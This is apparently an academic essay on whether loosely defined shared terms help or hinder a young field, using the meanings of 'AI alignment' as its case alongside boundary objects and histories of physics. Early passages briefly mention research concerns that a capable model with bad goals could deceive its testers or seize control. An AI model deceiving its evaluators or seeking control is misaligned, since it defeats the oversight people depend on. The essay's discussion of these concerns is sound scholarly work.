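# Do loosely defined shared terms help or hinder a young research field? The case of AI alignment

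## What it means to share a word but not its meaning

Two researchers can both call a language model "aligned", one because it reliably does what users ask and the other because she has found no sign that it works towards goals of its own. AI alignment is a research field whose central problem is commonly described as ensuring that artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human intentions or values (LaCroix, 2026, *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*). The work ranges from training chatbots to follow instructions to studying how people could keep control of a system more capable than its makers.

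That description leaves much open. "Intentions" alone can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, a consequence the user expected, or an outcome the user would have endorsed, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) sort the field's uses of the term by what has to match what. Some researchers call a system aligned if it does the tasks people give it. Others look at the system in its social setting, and consider a recommender that feeds addiction or polarisation misaligned even when it works exactly as its designers wished. Researchers who worry about catastrophe use "aligned" to mean that a highly capable future system will not steer the world towards outcomes people do not want, above all its own seizure of control.

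People who hold these different meanings can disagree about a single engineering change. Language models "hallucinate", meaning they produce fluent falsehoods, and anyone concerned with misinformation wants less of that. Someone concerned with takeover may object to the fix. Jha and colleagues argue that the same improvement makes a model more competent, and that a competent model with bad goals could be better at deceiving the people who test it. They haven't measured how often this happens, and list the rate among the questions for future experiments. But the possibility is enough to mean that the two researchers who approved the same model may only think they agree.

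Historians, sociologists and philosophers of science disagree about whether sharing words in this way helps or hinders a young field. Their cases come from physics, biology, the study of organisations and AI, and they do not always mean the same thing by a "loose" word.

### Several meanings, blurred borders and mistakes

Polysemy is when one word has several meanings. Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, adds that the meanings must be related, unlike those of "bank", which names both a financial institution and the side of a river by accident. The meanings must also be conventional. Calling an agile friend a gibbon does not give "gibbon" a second meaning, because nobody else uses the word that way, though a one-off use can become regular if enough people copy it. "Aligned" fits the definition well because its senses are related and each has a community of regular users.

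Vagueness differs from ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) describes a vague term as one with borderline cases. "Bald" is vague because it has one meaning but no clear boundary, whereas "bat" is ambiguous because it has several meanings. The two problems need different remedies. If everyone agreed that "aligned" means "follows instructions", people could still argue about a model that follows them nineteen times out of twenty. A threshold would settle that argument, but it wouldn't help people who mean different things by "aligned".

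A word can be polysemous even when everyone who uses it is thinking clearly. *On Ambiguity* (2026), a study of the word "fraction", assumes that words can be ambiguous but that each concept a word names has a precise definition. This assumption suits mathematics better than it suits most research, but two researchers can each have a clear idea of alignment and still mean different things by the word. Neither then feels any confusion that would prompt a question. This is how a hidden disagreement arises, a difference in belief or aim that goes unnoticed because both sides use the same word.

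A word with several meanings can be hard to tell from a word with one meaning that leaves details out. "Aunt" has only one sense, though it leaves open whether the woman is a mother's sister or a father's sister. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a test: "That bank isn't a bank" can be true, whereas "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" is a contradiction. The test mildly suggests that "aligned" has several meanings, because "This model is aligned, but it isn't aligned" makes sense once the speaker adds that the model follows instructions and also deepens prejudice. One could still claim that "aligned" is like "aunt", with a single meaning ("matches its target") and a target that each speaker fills in.

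Jha and colleagues reject a single underlying concept on stronger grounds. They argue that if one change to a system promotes alignment in one sense and sets it back in another, no single ideal can cover both. This doesn't follow, because a single ideal can have parts that conflict, as strength and lightness can in car design. The point hardly matters in practice, since a thin shared meaning hides differences over the target about as well as a set of distinct meanings does.

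Plain error belongs in neither group. In *Explaining ambiguity in scientific language*, Sterner (2022) says that a listener who finds that no known meaning of a word fits can conclude that the speaker misused it or try to construct a new meaning. Biologists call a species a "living fossil" if it has changed little since its origin, so a person who applied the term to a soap bubble would be misusing it. Somebody who says that a model follows instructions when it does not has made a false statement with a clear meaning, and better definitions would not have prevented the error.

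### Four outcomes of using a word with several meanings

Sterner distinguishes four outcomes by what the writer intends and what the reader can infer from the surrounding text, the setting and background knowledge.

A writer may use a word in one sense without giving readers enough context to tell which sense is meant. Sterner's example is the claim that most of the human genome is not "functional". This could mean that natural selection did not favour most of it for its effects, or that most of it does not contribute to anything the organism can do. Confusion between these senses lay behind a public quarrel over ENCODE, a project that analysed molecular activity along the human genome and rejected the claim that most of it is "junk". Critics replied that the project had mixed up the two senses, since it had not checked whether the activity had any history of selection.

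In other sentences, readers can tell at once which sense is meant. When a biologist writes that mutations with the function of improving lactose tolerance evolved by natural selection, "function" must have its evolutionary sense, and using the short word saves writer and reader some effort. But this depends on the reader as much as on the text. Sterner describes being puzzled that a database of parasites in wild "carnivores" contained no rodents, until a colleague explained that the word referred to a branch of the evolutionary tree and not to a diet.

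Sometimes the writer has no single meaning in mind, and each reader picks one that works. One reader of a warning about declining "biodiversity" may think of the number of species and another of genetic variety, and both can act on it. This is strategic ambiguity, which means leaving a meaning open because doing so helps the speaker or the joint effort. Sterner does not treat it as bad faith, since both readers may be better off for having understood the warning differently.

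A writer may also use a term in a sense it does not have yet. When biologists called a single gene a "living fossil", they extended a term for species and larger groups, and readers could see what they meant. Sterner considers this arguably a fruitful innovation.

The same word can have all of these outcomes. "Biodiversity" often has one exact meaning in a specialised article, such as the number of species in a region, and an open-ended one in an appeal to policymakers. So whether a word is too loose depends on who is reading it. Sterner advises avoiding a word with several meanings where readers lack the context to handle it, and using it where they have enough context and it helps with brevity, joint action or new ideas. He adds that as a community grows or becomes more mixed, communication gets worse unless its members work to maintain their shared background by training newcomers or revising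 terms. A young field that recruits from several disciplines at once is especially vulnerable to this problem, because a term that was safe among twenty colleagues may fail among two thousand strangers, even if the original twenty still use it in the same way.

### Two accounts of what looseness does

On the favourable account, loose words let people start work that they could not start if they first had to agree on what the words mean. Sociologists of science use the term "boundary objects" for things or concepts that several groups use in their own ways while treating them as the same. Sterner argues that loose words help because people often share aims only at a certain level of abstraction, and a loose word lets them talk at that level. He adds that when nobody yet understands a subject well, an open-ended term may reflect the state of knowledge more accurately than a precise definition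 would.

Some alignment researchers defend loose terms in their own field. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025), a proposal about AI far more capable than people, deliberately gives "aligned" no formal definition, on the grounds that ordinary use fixes its meaning and that a rigid definition can create loopholes or miss the term's intent. The worry about loopholes is serious. The rest of the defence relies on a superintelligence that can infer the intended meaning more reliably than any individual human, so it does not help two people reviewing a model today.

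Another defence of loose terms is that arguing about their meaning is itself valuable. Making Science Public's *Polysemy, safety and epistemic risks in AI discourse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a 2001 paper on the uses of ambiguity, summarises recent work by Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour on "ambiguity collapse". When a language model has to apply a contested term, it picks one reading, and people lose a chance to deliberate about what the term ought to mean. If that is a loss, a field that fixes its definitions early may suffer a similar one. The parallel is loose, since scientists who adopt a definition have at least had the chance to argue about it.

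If this account is right, people who would define a term differently should be producing joint work, and misreadings between them should be rare or easy to fix. Jha and colleagues criticize the current usage but grant part of this. They say that filtering a model's training data may appeal both to people who fear AI takeover and to people who worry about social harm, with little loss of usefulness. Sterner makes a more specific prediction, that speakers who use ambiguity strategically should choose the loose word more often with a mixed audience than within their own group. That pattern would show that speakers adapt the word to their audience, but not that the audience benefits.

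The case against loosely defined terms starts from a familiar experience. Two people argue at length, then discover that they meant different things and have nothing left to argue about. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls such disputes "usually impediments to understanding". *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019), which deals with a word that several disciplines use in their own ways, argues that taking complex concepts apart reduces needless arguments caused by loose use and competing definitions.

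False agreement may well be worse than needless argument, because an argument at least gives people a reason to ask what the other side means. Jha and colleagues say that the several meanings of "alignment" hide disagreements about values behind technical language. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that in public and policy discussion, "alignment" suggests moral harmony between machines and human values, while the technical work usually relies on narrow stand-ins, such as training a model on people's stated preferences. Developers can benefit from the reassurance of the broad sense and retreat to the narrow sense when challenged. On this analysis, this can happen without anyone intending to deceive, as long as the effect is foreseeable and institutions reward it.

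If this account is right, researchers should be citing results for claims that the results do not support. For example, a paper showing that a training method makes a chatbot more obedient might be cited as evidence about the risk of takeover. Groups should also be repeating one another's work because they do not recognise it under another description. Finally, disputes should change when somebody separates the meanings. Cohnitz proposes a version of this last idea as a test, but then qualifies it: a dispute is merely verbal if it ends once the parties have made all the terminological distinctions they can. Some disputes would then disappear, and others would shrink to a crux, a claim on which a change of mind would change one's position in the dispute. An apparent agreement might also turn into an open disagreement, which on this account counts as progress. If separating the meanings does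 not change a dispute, the shared word was not causing it.

Both accounts can be true of one field, and Sterner thinks the value of polysemy depends on the circumstances. A word might bring people together in a field's first years and mislead their students later. The accounts differ mainly over how much harm the misreadings do compared with the value of the joint work, which can't be determined from a list of successful collaborations or a list of blunders.

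### The missing comparison

Testing directly whether loosely defined terms help or hinder a field would require running the same field twice, with the same people, problems and money, but a stricter vocabulary the second time. Nobody can do this, so all the evidence is indirect.

Comparing fields that have loose terms with fields that have strict ones cannot easily show whether loose terms help or hinder research. Researchers may define their terms loosely because they do not yet understand their subject, in which case loose terms and slow progress would occur together even if the terms did no harm. A promising subject also attracts newcomers who use its words in new ways, so loose terms may be common in thriving fields without having helped them thrive.

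Sterner reports that two surveys of social science research on "organizational effectiveness" in the 1970s found 19 different measures in use, with little overlap between studies. This finding doesn't establish whether the loose term helped or hindered the research. The term may have kept researchers from building on one another's results, or it may have kept researchers who were trying usefully different approaches in contact. The subject may also have been so hard that no definition would have solved the problem.

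Evidence of cooperation is also easier to find than evidence of misreading, because cooperation produces papers, grants and conferences. A misreading that nobody notices leaves nothing to count, and the misreadings that people do catch are probably not typical, since they were bad or public enough to be noticed.

Ambiguity is hard to detect even with large collections of text. Studies of such collections often estimate how many meanings a word has from the variety of contexts in which it occurs. Sterner points out that this method cannot detect ambiguity within a single recurring context, and that it tends to confuse how often people use a word with how many meanings it has. It would miss the ambiguity if two researchers both wrote "we show that the model is better aligned" and meant different things.

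Jha and colleagues face the objection that they offer no citation analyses, surveys or interviews to support their claims. They reply that someone has to distinguish the meanings before anyone can count them, and that citation patterns may reveal separate communities without showing whether those communities' aims conflict. This reply is fair, but it leaves open how often the conflicts they describe occur in practice and what harm they do.

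Other substitutes also have limits. A historian can compare how a term was used before and after someone fixed its definition, but people tend to tighten a definition when they already feel the need, so the timing isn't random. A modeller can vary the vocabulary and hold everything else constant, but has to assume how much harm misunderstanding does, which is what we want to find out. Experimenters can give one group strict definitions and another group loose ones, but only for an afternoon, and a field takes years to form. The most informative cases are those with records of both what each party meant by the word at the time and what resulted from their using it together.

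## A field study of cooperation without consensus

In *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, Star and Griesemer (1989) studied how amateurs and professionals cooperated at the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, between 1907 and 1939. They used surviving records for at least some of the people who built the museum. They concluded that people don't need consensus to cooperate or to do successful scientific work, and their paper made the term "boundary object" widely known.

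The study is closer to history than to fieldwork, since the events were at least fifty years old when it was done. Susan Leigh Star, a sociologist, and James Griesemer, a philosopher, read letters between the museum's founder and its first director, along with field notebooks, teaching handouts and published essays. They also spoke to people who knew the museum.

### What each group wanted from the museum

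Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908 and paid for its building, staff and expeditions. She saw California's wildlife disappearing and wanted a record of it. She was also a collector and contributed more than 20,000 specimens herself. Her letters show great interest in how the staff preserved the animals but little in the content of scientific theories.

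Joseph Grinnell, her first director, wanted to build a theory of the environmental forces that drive natural selection, which Darwin had said little about. He planned to do this by studying how environments themselves change. He needed to know which species lived together in a particular place, at what time of day and in what season, and he needed comparable records from the same places over decades. He could not collect all of this without a lot of help.

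The university wanted money and prestige and accepted the museum as long as Alexander paid for it. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions, cared about conservation and hoped for recognition from scientists. Many of the trappers who supplied rare animals had little interest in science or conservation and wanted to be paid. Alexander complained in 1911 that it was almost impossible to persuade a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull.

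So the same dead bobcat could be merchandise to the trapper who caught it, a piece of vanishing California to Alexander and a data point to Grinnell, and none of them had to change their mind about what it was for.

The museum's organisers knew about these differences. When Alexander was upset that the university's president seemed to value her museum in dollars, Grinnell replied that this was only natural in a man of his position, and that the museum's real value stayed the same. He understood what the president wanted and worked around it. This limits what we can learn from the case about hidden disagreements. It shows that people can cooperate despite differences the organisers know about, which is easier than cooperating despite differences nobody has noticed.

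### Strict labels and loose objects

Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success to two things. The first is the strict rules Grinnell imposed for collecting. One of his handouts told collectors to number everything from an expedition in a single series, to record where they caught each animal down to the county and altitude, and to "Attend minutely to proper punctuation". A zoologist told Star and Griesemer that a specimen without a label "is just dead meat". Collectors were also to write full notes even when the details seemed worthless, because nobody could predict what later researchers would need.

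The rules specified how to collect specimens but not why. An amateur could follow them without knowing any evolutionary theory, and a collector who disagreed with Grinnell about evolution could still fill in a label correctly. Grinnell also had to keep the rules simple enough for people camping in the wilderness and chasing animals. Several other American museums adopted his methods, and Berkeley was still teaching them when Star and Griesemer wrote.

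The second thing was the boundary object, which Star and Griesemer define as an object flexible enough to adapt to the needs of each group that uses it, yet robust enough to keep a common identity across all of them. It is loosely structured when the groups use it together and tightly structured when one group uses it for its own work. It can be a physical thing or an idea. Star and Griesemer found four types at the museum and did not claim that the list was complete.

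Repositories are ordered, indexed collections from which each group can take what it needs without negotiating over purposes. The museum's collection of specimens was one. A second kind, called the ideal type, is a description that fits no particular case exactly and is vague enough for each group to adapt. For example, no individual animal perfectly matches the concept of its species, but amateurs and biologists could both use the concept to talk about what they had found.

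Objects with "coincident boundaries" have the same outline but different contents. California was one example. The collectors' maps of the state showed campsites, trails and good places to collect, while the biologists' maps had the same outline but showed shaded "life zones", an ecological classification. Each group could use its own map, and everyone still agreed on which animals counted as Californian. The last type of object was the standardised form, which collectors filled in when they caught an animal so that the same kinds of information came back from every site.

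The forms had to be rigid, since Grinnell could not have used forms that each collector interpreted differently. People could attach different meanings to California because they had agreed exactly how to write a label. The museum therefore only partly supports the idea that loose concepts help. Although the participants did not all agree on the purpose of the work, Star and Griesemer report that many shared the goal of preserving California's nature, that the others took part for money, and that all of them came to agree on keeping samples intact and well tagged.

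It is hard to say how much the boundary objects contributed, because Star and Griesemer don't compare the museum with one that had strict methods but no boundary objects, or with one that insisted on a common purpose. They call their discussion "suggestive rather than conclusive" and admit to a "managerial bias". The university's central archives kept the papers of the museum's administrators, while those of the amateurs were scattered. We have Alexander's opinion of the trapper's work but not the trapper's opinion of her rules, and a collector who gave up because the labelling seemed too fussy would have left little trace.

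### Star's later conditions

In a 2010 essay, *This is Not a Boundary Object*, Star tried to correct how people were using the term. The essay appears in German in her collection *Grenzobjekte und Medienforschung* (2017). She explains that many models of cooperation in the late 1980s assumed that people had to reach consensus first. She had wanted to explain how the groups she studied kept cooperating even though they seldom reached consensus and it was fragile when they did.

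Most people who took up the concept of a boundary object had kept only the idea that different groups can interpret the same thing differently. Star calls this "interpretive flexibility" and says it is true of any object, so it can't be what makes something a boundary object. She adds that the object has to take its form from work the groups do together and the information they need for it. The groups also have to move back and forth between a loose shared version and stricter versions that each makes for its own use.

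Star's study of brain research in nineteenth-century England gives an example of this movement. The physiologist David Ferrier mapped the functions of the monkey brain by stimulating its surface with electricity. He had no human subjects, so he copied the marked areas onto a drawing of a human brain. Star compares this to explaining the traffic in Cleveland with a plan of the Paris metro. The map was still a great success, because clinicians and laboratory researchers could use it to exchange data and refer to the same places. When either group needed an accurate map, for an operation or for studying brain damage, they adapted Ferrier's drawing to their own needs.

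Ferrier's map resembles the loose concepts of a young science more closely than the museum's specimens do, and it is a less reassuring case. The death rate from brain surgery fell from 100 per cent to about 60 per cent over the forty years Star studied, but she does not attribute any of this improvement to the map or say whether the map ever misled a surgeon. A map like this is safe only if the surgeons who use it know that it is rough and correct it before they operate.

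The conditions rule out many things that people have called boundary objects. Audiences often asked Star whether a national flag was one, since it means different things to different citizens. She replied that it could be in some circumstances, but that she would rather study how the people who make, advertise and distribute flags arrange their work. Reading Sociology (2011), a blog that summarised the essay, describes what Star had in mind as "something much stronger and concrete" than a symbol with many meanings.

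They also asked Star whether a single word could be a boundary object. She did not rule it out, because by "object" she meant anything that people act on or work with, including a theory. She suggested that when archaeologists and classicists worked together on the Rosetta Stone, a few of its words, or even one, could have been a boundary object for them. But she thought the concept was most useful for studying organisations, and that philosophers of language had better tools for words with several meanings.

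A vague word therefore qualifies only if the groups using it share a task and each group has its own strict version of the word for when it works alone. "Biodiversity", which Sterner describes as exact in specialised articles and open-ended in appeals to policymakers, could meet the second condition. Two researchers who both want AI to be "aligned" but have no work in common do not meet the first. The museum is evidence about objects that met both conditions, so anyone who cites it to defend a loose term needs to show that the term meets them too.

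Star also thought the loose stage tends not to last, because administrators and regulators try to turn the loose and strict versions into a single standard. She gives the example of digital mapping systems, which replaced older maps with coordinates and databases and so removed the difference between the map everyone shared and the map each group had adapted. Every standard leaves some things in categories such as "none of the above", and the people who deal with those leftovers may start new boundary objects, so looseness could keep returning as a field matures.

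### How much the concept explains

Star's audiences often asked her, with good reason, whether everything was a boundary object. By April 2016, Google Scholar had counted more than 6,300 citations of the 1989 paper. *Boundary Objects in Information Science* (Huvila, Anderson and colleagues, 2016), a review of the concept, lists cancer, water, gender, musical scores and metaphors among the things researchers have interpreted as boundary objects. If all these things qualify only because they can be interpreted flexibly, then calling something a boundary object conveys very little about it.

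Star's two extra conditions answer this objection well, but they leave less evidence than the citation count suggests, because a case counts only if somebody has documented both the joint work and the movement between loose and strict versions.

"Boundary object" is itself a loosely used term in a young area of research. It spread from the sociology of science to management, education, archival science and the design of software for groups. Huvila and colleagues report a study by Pilerot which found that the 1989 paper served as a boundary object for a scattered network of design researchers, who used it to share information. But researchers who found the term too rigid or too unspecific for their cases coined related terms such as "boundary negotiating artefacts", and Star had to write an essay explaining what she had not meant. The term's popularity helped it reach new fields, but many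 of the people who adopted it dropped two thirds of its content.

A more serious problem is that boundary objects help people cooperate by definition, since Star and Griesemer say that a boundary object satisfies the information needs of every group that uses it. We need to know how often a loosely defined term becomes a boundary object and how often it just causes confusion, and a study of one thriving museum cannot show that.

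Huvila and colleagues describe work by Westbrook and Finn on failures among agencies that deal with intimate partner violence. The agencies had different priorities and saw the problem differently, so their services and policies could fail to connect, with potentially serious consequences for survivors. Huvila and colleagues conclude that there is a fine line between a usefully vague term and one that is too indefinite, but they don't offer a rule for predicting which kind a term will be.

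In the early 1990s, Star was helping to develop a computer system that biologists could use to share data about a species of worm. Laboratories told her on the phone that they were using the system, but when she visited, staff at several of them could not show it to her. They explained that by "using" they meant they were just about to start. She did not think they were lying. She traced the confusion to the relationship between the developers and the biologists, who kept misreading each other because what was trivial to one group was an obstacle to the other. Star does not present this as a lesson about vocabulary, but the word "using" clearly hid a difference, and without her visits the developers could have gone on believing that they had users.

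Boundary objects also appear to be fragile in the conditions a young field creates. According to Huvila and colleagues, the literature suggests that a boundary object can survive changes to itself better than changes in the groups around it. They also read Star as saying that an object stops working as a boundary object when the groups become too large and varied, or too small and similar. Both points fit Sterner's warning about communities that grow or become more mixed.

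Critics have also asked who benefits from boundary objects. According to doc.surf's online encyclopedia entry *boundary object*, Huvila has used archaeological reports to argue that making a boundary object is always to some degree an expression of hegemony; that is, the object reflects the priorities of whoever had the power to shape it. Huvila and colleagues also cite Kimble, Grenier and Goglio-Primard, who hold that people can use boundary objects to steer a joint enterprise, for example by restricting the flow of information or giving more weight to some participants' expertise than to others'.

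The museum fits this criticism fairly well. Alexander hired and fired the staff and approved the expeditions. Grinnell decided what a proper specimen was, and collectors who wanted money or scientific recognition had to meet his standard. Star and Griesemer thank an anonymous referee for pointing out the limits of their model of cooperation, and they list coercion and silencing among the other ways groups settle conflicting demands. They reply that anyone who doesn't use coercion has to respect the other groups' interests to keep their cooperation, and that rules that merely impose one group's vision "are sure to fail".

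That reply seems too confident, since it isn't supported by an example of a failed museum and plenty of imposed standards last for a long time. But the amateurs do seem to have got what they wanted. They kept their camping trips and private collections, and Grinnell's dominance did them little harm because they had little stake in which theory of evolution he built from their specimens. In a field where groups disagree about which problems deserve attention, the group that shapes the shared term may take away something the others do care about.

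### "AI safety" and "AI" as boundary objects

In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) uses public documents to argue that "AI safety" works as a boundary object in American policy. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, safety means preventing unintended harms from ordinary use, including discrimination, through measures such as independent audits. SB 1047, a California bill, mainly addressed models that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. Wang points out that a model could be safe by either document's standard and unsafe by the other's.

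Wang finds both senses in Executive Order 14110, the White House's order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The order covers civil rights, disruption to jobs, biological security and the monitoring of foreign actors who train AI models. He concludes that several communities, each with its own idea of safety, shaped it.

The documents show that "safety" had several meanings and that a single order could accommodate them, but they don't show whether the word helped anyone work together. Wang describes a boundary object as giving communities a loose common understanding without a precise definition, which leaves out the conditions that Star thought people were neglecting. The blueprint and the bill could count as strict local versions, but he doesn't show anyone moving between them and a common version. An order that lists everybody's concerns could have come from real cooperation, or from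 officials who each added a section and ignored the rest. Finding out which would require drafts, minutes or interviews with the people who wrote it, and some record of what government agencies did with it afterwards.

Wang's essay also contains evidence for the opposite account. He argues that when fears about China merge with fears about catastrophe, export controls on computer chips start to look like a safety measure, and people overlook the possibility that rivalry with China increases the danger. In his view, terms such as "catastrophic risk" can serve particular commercial and political interests and shut down debate. He approves of Vice President Kamala Harris's open challenge to the shared meaning at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, where she asked of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, "is that not existential for her?" Although the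 cooperation Wang describes came from leaving "safety" vague, he hopes people will benefit from arguing about what it means.

The evidence is better for the word "AI" itself. Berman, Williams and Cohen (2025), in *The Benefits of Being Between (Many) Fields*, interviewed 90 academics from AI research networks in Britain, the United States and Australia. They argue that the field is strategically committed to having no shared definition of AI, because this helps researchers move between disciplines and between universities, companies and governments. Climate scientists, lawyers and artists use the label this way, as well as computer scientists.

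Not everyone can claim the label. Berman and colleagues found that passing as an AI researcher requires expertise that people in many different fields can recognise by their own standards. Applied work helps because a single project can satisfy a government funder, interest an industrial partner, attract press coverage and lead to publications in more than one discipline. This comes closer to Star's conditions than Wang's example does, because researchers from different fields work together and those in each field judge the results strictly in its own terms, while "AI" stays loosely defined across them.

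Interviews are good evidence of how researchers understand their own careers, and they can show that people find a loose label useful. They are weaker evidence of whether the label improves the research. The advantages that Berman and colleagues describe, such as resources, mobility and legitimacy, mostly benefit researchers and universities, and a field's members could have all of these while misreading one another's results. The interviewees also already belonged to AI networks, so the label had presumably worked well enough for them. Someone who lost a grant because two reviewers disagreed about what counts as AI would be less likely to appear in the sample.

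## Histories of physics: incommensurability and trading zones

Physics has longer records than the Berkeley museum or the AI networks, and some of them show what each group meant by a word and what happened when they used it together. Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian, concluded from such records that scientists with different theories may be unable to express everything they mean in each other's terms. Peter Galison, another historian of physics, concluded that physicists who mean different things by their words still cooperate because they can agree on what to do in a small shared area.

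### Kuhn's claim and how it shrank

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn described mature science as research guided by a paradigm, roughly the theory, methods and model solutions that a community takes for granted. Occasionally a community replaces one paradigm with another. Kuhn called the two paradigms incommensurable, a mathematical term for lengths with no common measure, such as the side and diagonal of a square. He thought supporters of the old and new paradigms would disagree about which problems a theory ought to solve, and would keep many of the same words but relate them to one another differently. He wrote that in some sense they worked in different worlds.

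In *Trading Zone*, Galison quotes a later passage in which Kuhn says that comparing two theories point by point requires a language that can express at least the observable consequences of both without loss. Philosophers in the 1920s and 1930s had hoped to build such a language out of reports of immediate experience. Kuhn thought the attempt had failed because what scientists report seeing depends on their theory.

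Kuhn used his own key term, "paradigm", loosely. Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic reader, counted 21 senses of it in The Structure of Scientific Revolutions, and Kuhn separated two main ones in a 1969 postscript. He spent much longer narrowing "incommensurable". By the 1980s he was defending only what he called local incommensurability, which affects a small group of terms that people have to learn together. In this view, most words keep their meaning when a theory changes, and scientists can use them to compare the old theory with the new one.

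The word "planet" illustrates what remained of the claim. Astronomers before Copernicus counted seven planets that moved against the background of the fixed stars: the Moon, Mercury, Venus, the Sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. They believed the Earth stood still at the centre, so they didn't count it as a planet. Followers of Copernicus used the word for bodies that go round the Sun, which added the Earth and removed the Sun and the Moon. The two lists share five bodies, but neither list contains the other.

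Kuhn argued that one vocabulary cannot contain both the old and the new senses of "planet" as kind terms. Kinds can nest, as dogs do within mammals, but they can't partly overlap, because people who use a kind term expect certain behaviour from everything it covers. An astronomer who put Mars in both kinds would have to expect it to circle both the Earth and the Sun. The older vocabulary also can't state the new theory properly. The old sense of "planet" included the Sun, so "The planets go round the Sun" would mean that the Sun goes round itself.

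Still, a single paragraph can explain the two senses. Kuhn accepted this, and said that a reader who follows the explanation has learned part of an old language and, like a bilingual person, must now keep track of which language is in use. Having to keep track is a much smaller obstacle than living in a different world.

### Davidson and Kitcher

Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) argued that it makes no sense to speak of a way of thinking that we could never translate. To interpret someone's sounds as speech, we have to work out what she believes and what her words mean, and we can't work out either without some idea of the other. So we start by assuming that most of what she believes is true by our own standards. If we still can't translate anything, we have no reason to think that she is speaking a language at all. If we understand most of what she says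 but fail in a few places, we can say of each either that she means something different by a word or that she believes something different about the same thing, and the evidence may not settle which. Davidson also noted that Kuhn had described the older sciences well in modern English.

This counts against the talk of different worlds, but less against Kuhn's narrower claim, which already grants that the two sides share most of their vocabulary. Davidson's point about the remaining gaps still matters for any study of loose terms. When two astronomers disagreed over whether the Earth was a planet, we can say that they used "planet" in two senses or that one of them was wrong about the Earth, and what they wrote may fit both descriptions. Someone who counts the meanings of a word in a field's papers will therefore sometimes be counting differences of opinion.

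In *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* (1978), Philip Kitcher looked at single uses of a term instead of whole vocabularies. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, which doesn't exist. Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury, collected a gas in which candles burned brightly, and called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without its phlogiston. According to Kitcher, the phrase referred to oxygen when Priestley described what it was like to breathe the gas, because he was breathing oxygen, but it referred to nothing when he used it for whatever remains once phlogiston has left the air. A chemist who rejected phlogiston could therefore judge Priestley's sentences one at a time and still accept many of his reports.

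Kuhn objected that this loses the connection between Priestley's statements. Priestley thought he was talking about one thing throughout, and he drew conclusions about phlogiston from what he had seen the gas do. A reader who puts "oxygen" into one sentence and a blank into the next can no longer see why Priestley thought the first supported the second.

I think Kuhn is right about what a historian needs to follow Priestley's reasoning, and Kitcher is right about what a later chemist needs to use Priestley's results.

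Kitcher's account is encouraging for a young field because it implies that a muddled term need not ruin the results reported under it, as long as the papers also record what was actually studied. Someone still has to sort those results, and Priestley could not have sorted his own because he didn't have the necessary distinction.

### Rival schools and a neutral symbol

Kuhn's main examples concern one well-organised theory replacing another, but he also discussed young fields. Before Newton, he wrote, nobody who studied light could take a common body of belief for granted, so each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. In the early eighteenth century, there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. On Kuhn's account, progress was faster once most researchers accepted Benjamin Franklin's theory and could study selected effects in detail.

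The electricians arrived at a theory that worked without first agreeing on definitions, so their history doesn't show that a field should settle its terms early.

In the 1969 postscript Kuhn added that the early schools each had a paradigm. Two such schools could be incommensurable in his later sense, provided each had a settled way of classifying things. If a school's members disagree among themselves, polysemy and vagueness describe their problem better. A researcher who writes "aligned, in the sense of following instructions" gets her meaning across to people who use the word differently, so the word's different uses are probably not incommensurable.

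Nordmann (1999), in *Establishing Commensurability*, describes how two schools of electricity came to use the same terms. Franklin held that there was one electrical fluid. He thought that when one person rubs a glass tube and passes the charge to another, the receiver ends up with more than the normal share of fluid and the giver with less, so he called the receiver "plus" and the giver "minus". Robert Symmer held that there were two fluids, each a real power that counteracted the other. He had noticed that a black silk stocking and a white one, worn on the same leg and then separated, attracted each other, while two stockings of the same colour repelled each other. Franklin's theory had trouble explaining why two bodies that both lacked fluid repelled each other. Symmer still ended up using Franklin's words, which he called "unlucky" because he saw nothing negative about the second power.

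In 1777 Georg Christoph Lichtenberg discovered that electrical discharges leave patterns in dust, and that positive and negative discharges leave very different ones. He hoped this would settle whether electricity was one fluid or two, and he wanted a notation that neither school could object to. He proposed +E and −E, which could stand for two electricities or for two states of one, so long as they cancelled like positive and negative quantities. The dust patterns did not settle the dispute, but with a shared notation researchers found that they could continue their work without knowing how many fluids there were, and they eventually stopped asking the question.

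This case, from a field with rival schools, supports the view that loose terms help. Lichtenberg deliberately left a meaning open, and the work continued. But the question he left open was narrow. Both schools applied the rule of cancellation in the same way and disagreed only about the physical picture behind it, which turned out to be unnecessary for their experiments.

He also tried to find common ground between the chemists who believed in phlogiston and those who did not, but Nordmann reports that he failed. This is possibly because the chemists' names for ordinary things referred to the disputed substance, so using a term like "dephlogisticated air" meant taking a side.

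### Galison's trading zones

Galison, who studied laboratory work, describes twentieth-century physics as separate groups of theorists, experimenters and instrument makers, each with its own journals, meetings and standards of proof. These groups don't all change at once. Experimenters kept measuring spectra through the quantum revolution of 1926–27 while the theory changed completely. Galison hoped that physics held together because its groups changed at different times, as a brick wall holds together when its joints don't line up.

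In *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison recalls that Kuhn's idea of incommensurability got him "good and stuck". By Kuhn's criteria, the groups Galison studied were distinct communities with different beliefs about what exists and how to show it. This implied incommensurability between colleagues in the same building as well as between successive periods.

Galison drew his answer to incommensurability from anthropology. In the sugar-growing Cauca Valley of Colombia, some peasants would hide a banknote in their hand while a priest baptised a child, believing that the note received the baptism and would later return to its owner with other notes. A landowner's shop accepted the note as ordinary money. The buyer and seller had incompatible ideas of what money is, but the sale went through without trouble. Galison's trading zone is a setting like this, where groups agree on the terms of an exchange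 without agreeing on what the exchanged things mean.

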